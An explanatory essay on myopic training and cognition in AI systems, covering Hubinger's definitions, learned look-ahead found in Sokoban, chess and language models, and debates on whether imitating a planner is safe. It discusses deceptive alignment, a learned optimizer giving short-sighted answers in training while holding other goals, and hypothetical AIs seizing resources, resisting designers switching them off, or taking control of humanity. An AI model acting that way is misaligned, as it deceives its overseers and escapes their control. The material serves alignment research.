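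Two training set-ups with the same best policy may also differ in how easily a system learns it. With immediate scores, the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, but after conversion to ordinary rewards, the agent must work this out again. Rewarding an agent according to Q* also requires knowing Q*, which nobody does for most real tasks. Defenders of myopic training therefore base their argument on who makes the forecast and how its errors spread, not on the value of γ.

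### Goals that stop at the agent's output

Hubinger himself proposes defining myopia by what the agent's goal is about, regardless of the training algorithm. He imagines a "Cartesian boundary" between the agent and the world, across which the agent receives information and sends actions. An agent is myopic if its objective is only about the action it sends across the boundary, and not about the action's effects on the world.

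A machine whose only goal is to output the word "twitch" would qualify as myopic. So would one whose goal is to output whatever Hubinger would write in reply to a question. The second machine may have to think hard about the distant future, because Hubinger might do so when writing his reply. It would use that thinking to get the reply right, and if the proposal works, its goal would not depend on whether anybody acted on the reply. In TekhneMakre's terms, the machine has short-sighted values but can reason about the long term.

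Under this definition, a short horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for myopia. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible one second from now has a very short horizon, but its goal is about the world, and it would seize a factory if it could do so within the second. Hubinger has also warned against goals about the agent's own experience, because an agent that wants pleasant inputs might gather resources to run simulations of itself receiving them. "Output" also has to mean the answer as the program defines it, not the memory cells that hold the answer, because a goal about memory cells is a goal about the physical world.

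Demski raised a harder problem, which is that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs if each output's score is the value of its expected results. The first conversion did this too, since "choose the action with the highest Q*" mentions only the action. Hubinger accepted this. He had considered requiring the goal to be a simple function of the output, but decided that simplicity was the wrong measure. He wanted a function that does not score the output by its consequences.

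That excludes giving the agent a reward of 15 for starting the six-step job because of what the job will bring. It allows a goal of matching what a certain person would choose, even if that person adds up the same rewards, reaches a total of 15 and starts the job. Hubinger's reason is that the person judges the effects of their own action, while nobody judges the effects of the machine's. The two goals are built differently, but they may lead to identical choices.

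Hubinger also acknowledged that a myopic agent might build an agent that isn't myopic, change itself into one, or behave as if it had struck bargains with other agents. He pointed to a decision rule called LCDT as proof that these problems can be solved. An agent following LCDT assumes that its choice has no effect on other agents' decisions or on its own later ones, so it sees nothing to gain by influencing them. But the rule needs a precise definition of an agent, and Hubinger thought this was too complicated for LCDT to be the final answer.

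In the same exchange, a commenter called dxu asked in what sense an optimizer that reasons successfully about distant events is still myopic. Hubinger replied that it is myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, which he called "the only sense that we actually care about". But this can't serve as the definition. If "myopic" means non-deceptive, then it is trivially true that myopic agents don't deceive, and the hard question becomes whether a capable agent can be myopic. The boundary account at least describes the agent's goal without mentioning deception.

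### Training that is blind to consequences

Language models made these distinctions more pressing, because the usual description of their training, predicting the next fragment of text, sounds completely short-sighted. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, separated three senses in which it might be. (The janus account published the post, but the text thanks janus as a reviewer, so the writer may have been someone else. The writer also acknowledged that GPT-4 had drafted most of the wording.)

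Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. Training on human text does not encourage it, because thinking ahead can improve predictions. For example, working out how the opponent would reply helps in predicting the next move in the record of a chess game. Value myopia, for a predictor, means having the accuracy of the next prediction as its only goal. Training doesn't fully encourage this either. The network reuses calculations from earlier points in a text when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts those calculations to be useful at both points. This may make the earlier predictions slightly less accurate in order to improve the later ones.

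Training is consequence-blind if the system's outputs have no effect on the data or targets it is later scored on. Training on human text meets this condition, because people wrote the text beforehand and no prediction can change what comes next. The network therefore gains by predicting a passage well, but not by making the passage easier to predict. In Demski's terms, these are separate channels, and the network gets credit for using only the first. TekhneMakre's list has no exact place for this property of the training signal, because it concerns cause and effect rather than time.

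Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on the post, showed how a model with only three parts can be myopic in one sense but not in another. A shared part reads a number x and passes a summary to two predictors. The early predictor has to give the xth Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it), and the late predictor has to give the next one. For x = 10, the answers are 55 and 89.

Suppose the early predictor is large enough to calculate Fibonacci numbers and the late one is not. The early predictor could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. The late predictor would then only have to add 55 and 34. But the early predictor is value-myopic, because training gives it no credit for the late predictor's success. The extra decimals make its own answer slightly wrong, so training removes them.

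The shared part is not myopic, because training adjusts it to reduce the errors of both predictors. If its capacity is limited and one number is easy to predict, most of that capacity will go to predicting the other. Oesterheld thought that this trade-off depends on limited capacity, and that a large enough network would not need to make one prediction worse to improve another. The shared part is still consequence-blind. During training, the late predictor receives the true value, 55, whatever the early predictor wrote, so steering the early answer would not make the late prediction more accurate. If the trainers gave the late predictor the early predictor's own answer instead, the shared part would have an incentive to steer that answer.

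A similar change happens when developers train language models on text that other language models wrote, or follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning. A model's outputs can then affect the data or rewards that shape it. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, it is unclear what this does to the model, in theory or in practice.

Consequence-blindness also doesn't limit what a model can predict. Asked to continue a story about a scheming minister, an accurate predictor will write schemes. These serve the minister's goals rather than the model's, but that doesn't make them safe if someone carries them out.

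### From myopic training to myopic cognition

Critics and defenders of myopic training agree that it need not produce myopic cognition. One reason, shown by the conversion to Q*, is that a system can earn a high immediate score by reasoning about the long term. Another is that training scores outputs, and different goals can lead to the same outputs. For example, a network that learns to copy an expert who is trying to build a bridge might work by predicting what the expert would do next, or it might have acquired the goal of building the bridge. If both methods give the expert's outputs on the training inputs, they receive the same scores.

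In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a general risk. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its trainers scored it on. Demski's parasites weaken a manipulation when many separate parts of a network compete for credit, but they offer no protection against a single structure that plans intelligently, because it can keep most of the credit for itself. Demski noted that such an optimizer could give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding less short-sighted values.

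Hubinger also found it quite plausible that far-sighted training could produce a myopic thinker. He cares far more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, because he sees myopic cognition as a solution to deceptive alignment. He still considers the distinction meaningful. Suppose a far-sighted learner has an odd habit, such as always turning left at one junction for no benefit. A system whose goal is to imitate the learner will also turn left, while a system that pursues the learner's reward will turn right. A system that wants to minimize its errors over many episodes would behave differently again, like the imitator that gives people very simple plans. These tests work only where the goals lead to different actions. If the learner were perfect, the imitator and the reward-seeker would take the same turn at every junction.

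Hubinger also defended short-sighted training for pure imitation, in which the overseer only writes an answer and a program measures how closely the machine's answer matches it. Nobody has to predict or assess what the machine's answer would lead to. If trainers later add rewards to correct early misjudgments, somebody has to assess the machine's actions, and the training becomes a form of approval. His critics replied that the benefit depends on whether the machine learns to imitate the overseer rather than pursue the overseer's goals, and that nothing about short-sighted training selects for imitation.

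A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* asked how training could encourage myopia in an optimizer whose workings nobody can see. The answer was that doing so by rewarding the right behavior would probably be extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a better understanding of what kinds of system training tends to produce. The alternative is to inspect the system's reasoning. Some researchers prefer to aim for myopia at every step, rather than over whole episodes, because they expect it to be easier to verify. In 2023 janus wrote that a method for enforcing or verifying any such property of a model's internal computation would be a huge success, but that it was not clear how to develop one.

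## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

A network that learned chess from a tree search might search internally, or it might only recognise patterns that usually go with good moves. It is hard to tell which from its play alone, so researchers have started to study what happens inside such networks. They mostly test for look-ahead, which means that a network represents something it may do or write later and uses this to choose what it does now. Planning in the narrow sense also requires evaluating the options. None of the networks described here has a built-in search procedure, so any look-ahead in them must come from training.

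The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as a future move, from a network's activity (the numbers it computes between input and output). If a probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not be using it. To check, researchers intervene by changing part of the activity and seeing whether the output changes. They can also trace circuits by following how each internal component influences the next, through to the output.

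### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that carries its activity over from one step to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, with no separate world model, yet it plays Sokoban well enough to rival programs that search with one.

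On its own, the network's behavior is only weak evidence of planning. At the start of a level, it often walks its player in circles before touching a box. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. The team's 2026 ICLR talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, concludes that the network learned to pace because each extra step gives it more computing time. But a collection of rules of thumb might also need a few passes to settle on an answer.

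*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested for plans directly. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted how the player would next arrive there. The probes did far better when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for these predictions. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes were blocked at first and then changed to a longer way round. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps.

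The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long path to the boxes and added network activity that meant "never" on the short path and "this way" at the start of the long one. The player took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they changed. When a box had a short and a long route, the same method worked 56% of the time in the first layer and 81% in the third. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time for the player's path and between 4% and 32% for the box's route.

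Taufeeque's team then worked out how the network builds its routes. Its activity consists of 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the board. The team sorted them by hand and found 59 that store routes. In a "down" channel, for example, high activity on a square means that a box or the player will move down from there. Some route channels mainly cover the next ten moves, while others cover the moves after those, up to the end of the level. When the team erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%. To match that number, they also erased 37 route channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

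The network starts a route by marking squares next to the boxes and targets. Certain connections then extend these marks a few squares at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, with a preference for straight lines. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it so that another can form. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. After the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

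The extending connections encode where each move leads, so they form part of a transition model, the component of a world model that predicts the next state. The researchers also found what their talk calls "sort of a value function". Targets add positive activity to a route and obstacles add negative activity, and the network follows the route with the strongest activity, much as a planner follows the highest value estimate. But the activity doesn't weaken as a route gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in training. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

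This comes close to planning even in the narrow sense, and it developed without anyone programming the network to search. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a real example of the learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. The network's internal goal differs slightly, but harmlessly, from the reward its trainers used. Four other separately trained networks had the same main mechanisms.

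Sokoban is a favourable case, however, because its rules never change, nothing is hidden, and this type of network stores information about each square in a separate place. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leaves open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

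### Chess without the search

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once, through 15 layers, and gives a probability for every legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It was trained to match the results of searches by an earlier model, so it learned from a planner.

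The researchers needed positions in which rules of thumb would fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each has a winning line at least three moves long, beginning with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions and copied its activity for a single square from the changed puzzle into the original. When they did this in one of the later layers for the square where Leela would move on its following turn, the log odds of the correct immediate move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the one where the immediate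 move lands, the most influential in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the immediate decision. The network passes information between squares through about 1.5 million weighted links, and one of them often connects the later move's landing square to the immediate move's. Setting this single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the later landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

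Because the puzzles were so unusual, these results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines, but the network's look-ahead varied a lot between positions.

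Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, Leela had the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different one at the end. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead in these puzzles were similar to those in the puzzles it solved, but somewhat weaker.

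The late layers seem to favour safe moves strongly enough to override a winning move the network has already found. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the kind of search that Leela learned from, which put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the training target didn't cause the failures. From the outside, Leela appears to have missed a checkmate that it had found internally. Short-sighted behavior is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks foresight, and finding a look-ahead mechanism doesn't guarantee that its results will reach the output.

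### Why a next-token predictor looks ahead

Chess and Sokoban reward players for what happens several moves later. The first stage of a language model's training scores only its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word), but thinking ahead can still improve that prediction.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple example, because it depends on the next word. If the next noun in a text is 80% likely to be "orangutan" and 20% likely to be "gorilla", the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 80%. A model that ignored the noun could only use the general frequency of each article, and would do badly here because "a" is much more common. Anticipating the noun improves the model's score on the article, even if the model is not scored on the noun.

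Soon after the release of ChatGPT, a forum user informally tested this on its predecessor, GPT-3. Given a description of a fierce orange predator from India, the model was more likely to write "a" than "an", which is correct before "tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either. The user attributed the split to people often writing "a orangutan", including on well-known websites.

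This test used a handful of prompts, and the different wording of the two descriptions might have favoured one article even if the model inferred nothing about the animal. The user suggested a stricter test in which the prompts are identical except for an arbitrary marker that indicates which kind of noun the model should end on.

Others in the discussion objected that even a clean result wouldn't show that the model is non-myopic in the sense that matters for safety. The model infers "orangutan" to get "an" right. A model that valued later scores might instead choose a less likely article because an easier noun usually follows it. Ordinary training on human text is consequence-blind, so it doesn't encourage this.

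### Storing work for later tokens

A language model reuses its earlier calculations when it predicts later tokens, so training can also teach it to compute things at one token that are useful only for predicting a later one.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why a network's activity at one token helps with later ones. In "pre-caching", the network computes something irrelevant to the present token because it may be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps most with the present token happens to help later too. To distinguish them, the researchers used a form of myopic training in which errors at later tokens never change the calculations at earlier ones. A network trained this way can still read its earlier activity, but it doesn't learn to prepare it for later use. If it does much worse than an ordinary network,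 the ordinary one must have been pre-caching.

One experiment used a task designed to reward preparation. At each step, the network receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, it only has to repeat x. When the switch is on, it has to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous values of x. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each step and store it for later.

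Ordinary training produced this storage even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each stored value about a 90% chance of never being used. At that setting, the ordinarily trained network had a scaled error of 0.096, while the myopically trained one had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

The result was much weaker for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. The average error, measured as cross-entropy, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. This difference of 0.12 means the myopically trained version typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopically trained version kept most of the benefit of earlier activity. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation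 for small models. At the start of a text, the myopically trained version did slightly better than the ordinary one, because it used all its computation to predict the present token.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. The researchers repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap became significant at the larger sizes. They started from models that had already finished ordinary training, so part of the gap could come from the difficulty of undoing that training. Earlier informal experiments, with networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, also found that myopic training hurt performance more in larger networks, but the people who ran them didn't publish figures.

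Pre-caching isn't necessarily planning. In the sine task, the network stores an ingredient that it may need, without choosing any future action.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets are a better test of planning, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and the words before it have to lead to it. A writer can choose the rhyme before starting the second line and work towards it, or start writing and look for a rhyme near the end. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it planned its rhyme ahead. Taufeeque's team points out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts examined, whereas their own analysis of connections applies to every input.

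*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if the model encodes a later token in advance and this encoding influences the tokens before it. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on a poem task where Haiku had planned, but still produced a valid poem. On programming exercises, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, with no clear pattern. In some cases it planned towards a wrong answer.

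Look-ahead depends on more than model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of nearly the same size. In Gemma, an internal feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line, and researchers can change the coming rhyme by intervening there. Llama's corresponding feature isn't active at the line break, and intervening there doesn't change the rhyme.

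In the Gemma 3 family, larger models carry more information about the rhyme word at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares how well probes predict the rhyme word from activity at the line break and from activity at the first word of the new line. The line break's largest advantage rises from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. Probes can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

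*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also finds a recognisable rhyming circuit only in larger models, but the circuit starts late. Qwen-3 14B, for example, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "stayed" with a line ending in "laid". It began the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and led to the rhyme. This look-ahead covers a few words, which works well enough for a short line of verse.

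The task also affects how far ahead a model looks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activity contains about tokens further and further ahead. On text generated from a formal grammar, the amount fell steadily with distance. On a long path-finding task, which is easier to solve backwards from the end, it stayed fairly high for distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

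### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can lead a network to look ahead for a different reason. When the Sokoban network walks in circles, it gets no immediate reward and loses 0.1 per step. Training can reinforce this behavior only because solving the level brings +10 and some of the credit passes back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of zero, training would never favor walking in circles.

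*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also shows that the network's planning developed along with its ability to benefit from time to think. The researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better their probes could read plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when they gave it time to think.

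When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they can score a whole answer or a whole task. The words the model has already written affect what it writes next, and so they can affect the score. Suppose it begins a difficult problem by listing the constraints. Human authors may rarely write such a list, so it could be a poor prediction of human text, but training will reinforce it if it makes a correct answer more likely. The training is no longer consequence-blind, so the model has an incentive to choose words for what they lead to.

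It is hard to tell from a network's outputs alone whether it has learned to look ahead. One proposed test asks a model to choose at random between two neutral labels, "A" and "B", where B stands for an offensive phrase. In one version the model gives only the label, and in the other it must also repeat the phrase the label stands for. If it avoids B more often in the second version, the coming phrase must be affecting its choice. A critic replied that a pure predictor would show the same bias if it expected the speaker to be inoffensive. The proposers would therefore leave out any instruction to be polite, but training may have taught the model to expect a polite speaker anyway.

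Reinforcement learning may also build on look-ahead that a model already has. Another participant in the discussion suggested that, at first, it mostly finds ways to gain reward from predictions the model already makes about later text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives this view some support by showing that Gemma-2-2B could plan both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning seemed to refine its planning, possibly by helping it choose between competing plans.

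But instruction tuning is very different from reinforcement learning on tasks with hundreds of steps. In the survival-game experiments by Paglieri and colleagues, people could steer a model with written plans only after reinforcement learning. That training changed how reliably the model acted on a plan, which studies of single couplets can't measure.

### A line of verse and a week's work

In the experiments on couplets, the rhyme is perhaps ten tokens ahead, and a model can write that many in about a second. Planning over days requires keeping a goal through many interruptions, predicting how other people will respond, and revising the plan when they respond differently. The experiments don't test for these abilities.

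A network can also do only so much look-ahead in one pass. Leela has 15 layers to work out a move, and the Sokoban network has nine layers' worth of calculation per step. The Sokoban network gets further by carrying its unfinished routes over to the next step. A language model can do something similar by writing its plan down and rereading it later, and a plan for a week's work would probably take this form. A model can write a sensible schedule for the coming month even if it improvises its rhymes, and choosing rhymes early does not imply any preference about what happens next week.

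Looking only a few steps ahead can also cover a long time. If each step of an agent's work starts an experiment that runs overnight, looking two steps ahead covers two days. The mechanism might be no more complex than the one Leela uses to find its next move, as long as the agent can predict the results of its experiments as well as Leela can predict an opponent's reply. In Sokoban and chess, such predictions are easy because the rules are fixed and everything is visible.

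These studies also measure foresight rather than the weight a system gives to what it foresees. Even the Sokoban network, which gives up reward now for more later, plans only to the end of a level, where its training episodes ended.

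## Whether imitating a planner is planning

An agent can finish a long job without looking ahead if it copies someone who did. The six-step job gives a reward of −1 on each of the first five steps and +20 on the sixth, while stopping gives +1. Suppose an expert plans only two steps at a time but adds a value estimate for everything after them. After two steps of work, three losses of 1 and the reward of 20 remain, so the estimate is 17. The expert's total for working is −1 − 1 + 17 = 15, which is more than the 1 for stopping, so it starts work.

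A network now learns to copy the expert's three plans, each of which is "work, work". The network finishes the job and earns 15 without searching or adding up rewards. An expert with no value estimate gets −2 from its first two steps and stops, and a network trained on that expert's plans stops too. Both experts search equally far ahead and differ only in the value estimate, which never appears in their plans. Short plans can therefore reflect rewards that come after their last step.

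If the final payment drops to 3, the whole job is worth −2. An expert who learns of the change lowers the estimate from 17 to 0, calculates −2 and stops. The plain imitator, whose only input is the number of steps it has done, keeps working until someone retrains it.

But the expert stops only because it updated its estimate. If nobody corrects the stored 17, the two-step search doesn't reach the new payment until after four steps of work. By then the remaining rewards are −1 and +3, so finishing is better than stopping. An imitator can also do better if it sees the final payment and its training examples cover many different payments. The expert works whenever the payment is above 6, because the payment minus the five losses must exceed the +1 for stopping. A network can learn that threshold from the examples, and it will then turn down the job when the payment is 3, without searching.

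### A safe planner that nobody can run

Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, debated a much more ambitious imitator in the comments under Hubinger's 2021 post on myopic agents. Hubinger claimed that a system could reason about the distant future solely to output what a safe planner would. His example of a safe planner was HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question can first put smaller questions to copies of the whole arrangement, each of which is also a person who can consult copies. Someone working out how a city should prepare for floods in fifty years could ask one copy about rainfall and another about building costs, and those copies could divide their questions further. If everyone asks five others, the tenth round alone needs nearly ten million people. HCH is therefore too large for anyone to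 run, though a machine might be able to predict its answers.

Yudkowsky compared Hubinger's plan to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, because finding such a system was the whole difficulty and the rest of the plan covered what to do afterwards. He argued that, to matter, the AI would have to do something drastic, such as designing microscopic machines whose effects on the physical world stay coherent for hours and days. In his view, that work is far-sighted whatever system carries it out. A computer's transistors contain no models of the future either, but we can't infer from that what the computer can bring about.

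TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans bring about chosen, far-reaching results must have reasoned about those results. One reason to believe it, given by a participant called TurnTrout, is that anyone who wants to be sure of reaching a shop has to act differently when the usual road is closed. A very ambitious plan has to cope with many such obstacles, and one of them might be the AI's designers trying to switch it off.

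Hubinger accepted both the law and the reason for it. In his proposal, the machine reasons about distant consequences only to find out what HCH would say.

The imitator in the six-step job reaches a distant payment without reasoning because the expert did the reasoning before training, so it only seems to break the law. It can handle only the obstacles that the expert's examples covered. To handle new ones, an imitator must do more of the reasoning itself.

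This creates a dilemma, which dxu described on Yudkowsky's behalf. An imitator will be too weak for the work if it leaves out the planner's far-sighted reasoning, and as dangerous as the planner if it reproduces that reasoning in full. According to dxu, deception and useful strategy come from the same kind of reasoning, so building a filter that removed only the deception would be as complicated as solving the whole alignment problem.

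Hubinger answered that he didn't want a filter. A copy of something deceptive will deceive, so people should copy something that isn't deceptive. They can't run the original instead, because the planners that might be both safe and powerful enough, such as HCH, are too inefficient.

On this view, imitating a planner doesn't make it any safer. Imitation only makes it practical to run a planner that would otherwise need an impossible amount of computation, so safety depends on the choice of planner. John Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to say that this only moved the difficulty into HCH, which would be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but agreed that it was probably too weak, and he suggested stronger targets to imitate. In one, the machine looks for the hypothesis that scores highest when its plausibility before seeing the data, as judged by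 HCH, is multiplied by how well it fits the data. dxu compared such additions to extra gears on a perpetual motion machine, which make the flaw harder to find without removing it.

### A million years of Bob

Another participant, Edouard Harris, restated the argument using the example of Bob, a clever and trustworthy man. If someone could run Bob's brain as software at a million times its usual speed, Bob could spend a million years working out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and only one year would pass. Nobody can copy a brain, but a network might learn to respond as Bob does. In Harris's account, the copy still plans and pursues goals as Bob does, and short-sighted training is only a precaution against introducing new motives during the copying. Harris thought the main weakness was the difficulty of finding a Bob whom people would trust this much.

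Yudkowsky thought the main weakness was the copying. He expected some other AI to end the world many years before faithful copies were possible, and he expected imperfect copies to become lethal when people used them for vast amounts of work.

Suppose Bob makes 1,000 decisions a day and the copy decides differently from him once in every million decisions. A tester would have to watch for almost three years to expect a single difference, but over a million years there would be about 365,000. Most of them might be harmless slips. If the copy has a goal of its own, however, the differences could be concentrated in the decisions that matter most.

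Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky about straightforward copying. He wrote that a network that merely behaves like Bob is not safe to scale up, and probably not even safe to train, because it may have a different goal that happens to produce similar behavior. He wanted a system whose goal is to match what a scaled-up Bob would do.

Wentworth described a more modest argument, that an AI imitating people who work on alignment is at least as likely as they are to solve it, and may have more time. The argument requires the AI to imitate them accurately and to work as they actually would. Wentworth thought an arrangement like HCH would do worse than people doing ordinary research.

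*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that, in theory, an imitator can limit the danger from copying errors by asking the person it is copying for help, which it does less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with that person in charge throughout, the proof puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. This requires someone who can answer the imitator's questions. The real Bob can't keep up with a copy that thinks a million times faster, and nobody can ask HCH a question.

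### Whether a copy can plan further than the original

An imitator might also go wrong by planning further ahead than the human it imitates. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible network trained to imitate human decisions should end up approximating the process behind them, including planning, but is unlikely to get that process exactly right. For example, if the human plans over a limited horizon, the network might learn to plan the same way but without the limit. It could then have instrumental goals that the human never had. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters, since the errors may be harmless and designers could choose networks that are unlikely to plan.

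Extending the six-step job shows how this might happen. An expert never counts rewards beyond the sixth step, and no job in the training examples has more than six steps. The rules "add up the first six rewards" and "add up all the rewards" fit these examples equally well, and the second is simpler. Then someone offers a ten-step job with nine losses of 1 and a final payment of 20. The expert counts six losses and declines, while an imitator that has learned the simpler rule calculates a total of 11 and accepts. A single training example of the expert declining such a job would have ruled out the simpler rule.

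Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, reply that human data is full of such examples. They take Krueger's worry to be that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and the best possible way may include taking control of everyone first. But no human has ever behaved like that. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't take over the world to get it right. An imitator clever enough to seize power should be able to tell human behaviour from perfect planning. It would also be odd for it to conclude that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few.

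This is a convincing reply to the idea that an imitator would leap from human planning to perfect planning. It is weaker against Krueger's own example, where the horizon grows only in cases the training data didn't cover. Cohen and Hutter's general argument has a similar gap. They write that an imitator that gained total control over humanity would be imitating humans very poorly, because no human has done that. A critic objected that no human has ever had the opportunity, so we have no data on what a human would do with it. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, because it seemed unlikely to give a system that much power.

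Yudkowsky has also argued that a system able to predict human planning must contain a component that can plan, and that this component could pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose one component of the imitator works out how to manufacture computers using only keystrokes. It returns a list of emails to send and payments to make, but no computers appear until something acts on the list. This answers the concern about a component pursuing its own goals. It is less reassuring when a developer connects the imitator to an email account, because the imitator then carries out the plans of whoever it imitates, whether those plans are good or bad.

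An imitator may also have to plan its own thinking. Predicting a person well can mean deciding which parts of a problem to attend to, and a component that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Yudkowsky also argues that this component seeks control over the world to achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that its goal ends when the prediction is finished, and that it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest model of its situation would therefore cover only the computation. On this view, an imitator can contain a planner that does not regard the outside world as something it can change.

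### A chess engine copied without its search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a planner's skill a neural network can learn by imitation. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and analyzed them with Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. For every legal move, Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates would take a single machine about 24 years. The researchers then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

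The network scores every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. This is close to giving a short-sighted agent Q* as its reward, because each score summarizes a search through future moves. The network can't rely on memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament to compare their networks with Stockfish and two other chess programs, each with and without its search.

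| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Stockfish, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Copy of Stockfish, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Copy of Stockfish, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used to produce the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
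| Leela Chess Zero, full program | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full program | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |

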